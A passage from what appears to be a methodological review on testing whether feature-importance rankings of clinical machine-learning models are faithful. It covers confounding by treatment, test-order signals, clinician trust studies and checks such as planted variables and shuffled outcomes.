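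In the final version, Meng and colleagues broadened the comparison. They pooled the variables from six severity scores, which gave 37 inputs, and the top 50 inputs from each of the five networks, which gave 65 of the 164. The two lists shared 26 inputs, well above the roughly 15 expected if the 65 had been chosen at random.

Beating chance is easy, though, because the 164 inputs include items such as chest tube output and alarm settings. A better comparison would be a simple correlation ranking or one of the methods that did no better than random in the removal test, but Meng and colleagues report the overlap only for ArchDetect. If permutation had also recovered 26 of the 37, the overlap would not be evidence in favour of ArchDetect.

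They suggest that the 39 important inputs outside the severity scores could give doctors new insights, but some of these inputs are probably not new. The 39 appear to include creatinine and a platelet count, which severity scores already use, and the input table lists each twice under different names.

The top 50 inputs for the most accurate network included the oxygen level at which a bedside monitor sounds its alarm. None of the other four networks had it in their top 50. Staff choose that limit, so it may reflect how ill they think the patient is or what care they plan to give.

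### Searching the literature afterwards

Chang and colleagues searched the literature to check their dropout ranking of the 903 genes in the model of response to bortezomib, a drug for multiple myeloma. Earlier studies had linked the top-ranked gene, NR1H2, to myeloma that does not respond to such drugs, and the second, BLVRA, to cells that do respond.

A random forest also ranked BLVRA second, so that gene doesn't favour the dropout ranking over the forest's. The forest ranked FOSL1 first. Chang and colleagues found no direct link between FOSL1 and response to bortezomib, but they found an indirect one through the gene's role in bone cells and the drug's effect on bone loss. They therefore found some connection for all three genes they discuss, but they don't discuss the other eight genes in the dropout method's top ten.

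A link to either response or resistance counted as support, which made success even easier. Interpreting the result requires knowing what share of the 903 genes a determined search could find a link for. If the share is 70%, two genes picked at random will both have a link 49% of the time, compared with 1% of the time if the share is 10%.

A fairer search would mix the top ten genes with ten random ones from the same 903. The person searching would decide beforehand what counts as a link and would not know which genes were top-ranked and which were random. This would take perhaps a few days, and the results could easily count against the method.

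### Several methods against known predictors

La Cava, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretation of machine learning predictions for patient outcomes in electronic health records*, ran a more demanding comparison, in which some methods could do worse than others. They used records from 899,128 patients of the Geisinger Health System in Pennsylvania to predict seven diagnoses, including diabetes, kidney disease and Alzheimer's disease. Their models were logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees. None was a deep network, but the logic of the test also applies to deep networks.

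For the two tree models, the paper compares permutation importance with the Gini score, which adds up how much each variable's splits improve the trees during training. On diabetes, the Gini score for boosted trees ranked age and the anion gap, a measure of blood chemistry, highest. Permutation importance on the same model produced a list much closer to the expected one, which included the HbA1c test for long-term blood sugar, average glucose and body mass index. Across all seven diseases, the rankings from the forest and the boosted trees were also more similar under permutation (a squared correlation of 0.95) than under the Gini score (0.85).

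The result for age is stronger evidence than the match with clinical expectations. La Cava and colleagues matched every patient who had the disease with a control of the same sex and age quartile, which removed most of the information that age could provide. A high score for age was therefore suspicious, regardless of whether doctors consider age a risk factor. La Cava and colleagues attribute the high score to the Gini score's known bias towards variables with many possible split points.

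La Cava and colleagues are less convincing on oesophageal reflux. They expected body mass index to be the main risk factor, but the forest's permutation ranking placed the anion gap, glucose, ethnicity and triglycerides above it. They suggest that the models predicted reflux too poorly to be interpreted clinically. Yet at one year before diagnosis, the boosted trees had a median AUC of 0.85 for reflux, the same as for Alzheimer's disease, whose ranking they accepted as sensible. The reflux ranking could accurately describe a model that had learned something odd about how doctors record reflux, but nobody investigated further.

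### Plausible variables used for the wrong reasons

Asthma looked protective in the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues analysed because hospitals treated patients with asthma urgently. Caruana (2017) adds, in slides on the original project, that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

A standard importance ranking of one of the project's neural networks could easily have missed the problem, because permutation importance, keep probabilities and saliency have no sign. All three could correctly show that the network relies on asthma, and a doctor would find this plausible because asthma is a recognised danger in pneumonia. None of them would show that the network lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma. Averaging the absolute values of integrated gradients also loses the direction of the effect. A plausibility check should therefore cover the sign of each effect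 as well as its rank.

Treatments cause the reverse problem, in which something helpful looks harmful. Suppose that 60% of patients with failing lungs would die without a ventilator and 40% die with one, while 5% of other patients die. If doctors ventilate everyone whose lungs are failing, the death rate is 40% among ventilated patients and 5% among the rest. A good model will therefore give ventilated patients a much higher risk, even though ventilation saves a third of those who would otherwise have died. Mechanical ventilation ranked fourth in Chang and colleagues' list for intensive care. Doctors would probably find that ranking reasonable, and it is reasonable as a sign of severity, but it can't be used to decide whether to ventilate a patient.

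*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this could mislead someone at the bedside. A network predicted that a ward patient was at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care. Integrated gradients gave a high score to the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving. A second method searched for changes that would bring the predicted risk below the alert threshold. It proposed a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less oxygen. These changes may describe the network accurately, but turning down the oxygen of a patient who needs it could be fatal.

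Test orders can make a ranking look reassuring even when the model is of little use. For diabetes, La Cava and colleagues expected the presence of an HbA1c test to predict the diagnosis one day ahead, and it did. Doctors order that test when they suspect diabetes, so the model is largely predicting that a doctor will confirm a suspicion. For Alzheimer's disease, vitamin B12 tests ranked high because doctors use them to rule out another cause of memory loss. Both rankings make clinical sense, but neither is evidence that a model could identify the disease before a doctor suspects it.

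Text and drug-safety reports contain similar signals, which look odd in a ranking but are informative. In *The added value of text from Dutch general practitioner notes*, the strongest term for predicting death in patients with chronic lung disease was the Dutch word for "visit", probably because family doctors make home visits to people too ill to travel. For hospital readmission, it was "CT". In *Antibiotic-associated adverse events in bone and joint infections*, five of the top 20 variables described the report itself, such as its year and whether a physician had filed it. The paper warns against interpreting these variables as causes.

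A developer can test whether a model relies on a test's result or on the decision to order it by removing the results and keeping the record of orders, as Du and colleagues did for asthma. If the AUC barely changes, a biological explanation of the test's high rank would need other evidence.

### Rankings by clinicians, and their reactions to explanations

Brown and colleagues asked clinicians to rank variables before showing them the model's rankings. The participants were 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres; another 23 started the survey but did not finish. The model was an LSTM trained on 284,302 hospital admissions with 55 variables. Each participant read five realistic high-risk cases and named the five variables that best indicated the risk. They then saw three types of explanation in random order and could revise their list after each one.

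The study was not designed to test faithfulness, and its initial rankings would be hard to use for that. Participants saw only 13 of the 55 variables, chosen because at least one explanation in the study used them. Five variables picked at random from those 13 would include an average of 1.9 of the network's top five, compared with 0.5 if picked from all 55. Some agreement between the participants' rankings and the network's would therefore result from how the researchers chose the variables.

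Brown and colleagues instead measured how the explanations changed people's views. Participants rated their agreement from −2 to +2.

| Explanation | Increased trust in the prediction | Ranks changed per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual (what would change the prediction) | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Rule (conditions sufficient for the prediction) | 0.30 | 0.68 |

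After adjustment for factors such as the case and the order of presentation, integrated gradients increased trust significantly more than the other two, and also changed more of the participants' rankings. The differences are small on a five-point scale. Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted to see several types of explanation together.

Greater trust is good only if the explanation is trustworthy. The study included no deliberately false explanations, so it can't show whether clinicians would have trusted them less. Brown and colleagues caution that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong. Haas and colleagues describe a similar danger in a study of radiologists, where heat maps improved diagnostic accuracy overall, but radiologists who saw them overruled incorrect outputs less often.

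Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about explanations for one heart failure patient. Most preferred SHAP because its charts were easy to read, and they found rules too superficial. These preferences are useful for designing a display, but a chart can be easy to read even when its ranking is wrong.

The kidney disease literature has even less evidence from clinicians. Of the 169 studies that Suleiman and colleagues reviewed, 16 used an explicit explanation method, and none had clinicians comprehensively validate the explanations. Two other studies compared a model's predictions with clinicians' judgements, but neither explained its model. The review searched only one database, so it may have missed some studies.

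### Checks that can fail

For a check to be useful, the developer must decide in advance what result would count against the ranking. One such check uses planted variables. The developer keeps the real patient records, which preserves the correlations between variables, but generates artificial outcomes from a known formula, as Chamma and colleagues did with UK Biobank. If the network predicts these outcomes well, a good method should recover the variables in the formula, apart from those with close substitutes.

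Planting a shortcut in the data tests whether a method can expose a flawed model. Suppose 10% of patients die, and the developer adds a meaningless column, "bed code", that equals 1 for 90% of those who died and 10% of those who survived. The death rate is then 50% among patients with a 1 and 1.2% among the others, so any competent network will use the column. A faithful ranking should put the bed code at or near the top, where it will clearly make no clinical sense. If a method ranks age and lactate first and the bed code twentieth, the list looks plausible but doesn't reveal the flaw. Permutation importance should pass this test almost automatically, because shuffling the column removes the shortcut, so the test is more informative for gradients and learned masks.

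Shuffling the outcomes tests whether a ranking depends on anything the network learned about the disease. The developer randomly assigns each patient's outcome to another patient, retrains the network and computes the ranking again. If the new ranking resembles the original, the resemblance comes from the inputs or the method.

This can happen even in a linear model. Suppose we add a third marker, unrelated to the two kidney markers, and fit all three to shuffled outcomes by least squares, so that every weight is noise. The variance of the third marker's weight is about σ²/n, where σ² is the outcome variance and n is the number of patients. For each kidney marker it is about σ²/(n(1 − 0.9²)), so the kidney weights are typically 2.3 times as large. Saliency would tend to rank the kidney markers first, and a doctor might find that ranking convincing even though the model has learned nothing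 about the disease.

The same control could give Meng and colleagues' overlap a proper baseline. They would retrain on shuffled outcomes 19 times and count how many of the 37 severity-score inputs appear in each set of important inputs. If their observed overlap of 26 exceeded all 19 counts, the p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05. Passing would show that the overlap depends on the real outcomes, but a simple correlation ranking would probably pass too, so the test would not show that the method is faithful.

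Expert rankings are a better test when the experts commit to them before anyone computes the model's. The timing matters because participants in Brown and colleagues' study changed their lists after seeing explanations. The experts should choose from all the inputs, state the direction of each effect, and list variables that ought not to matter. Using several experts who work separately also shows how much they agree. If two cardiologists share only three of their top five variables, a method that shares three with each of them has done as well as anyone could expect. This test still measures plausibility, and only the planted variables and removal tests address faithfulness directly.

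Developers can check whether a variable stands for local practice by running the trained network on a second hospital's patients and recomputing the loss-based permutation scores. If that hospital treated pneumonia patients with asthma no faster than other patients, asthma would raise the risk of death, so counting it as protective would make the network's predictions worse. Shuffling the asthma column would then lower the loss, giving asthma a negative score. Only 21 of the 169 kidney studies tested their models on patients from another institution, region or independent cohort, so most could not look for such changes. The check would also miss the problem if doctors at the second hospital treated asthma patients urgently too, as most probably would.
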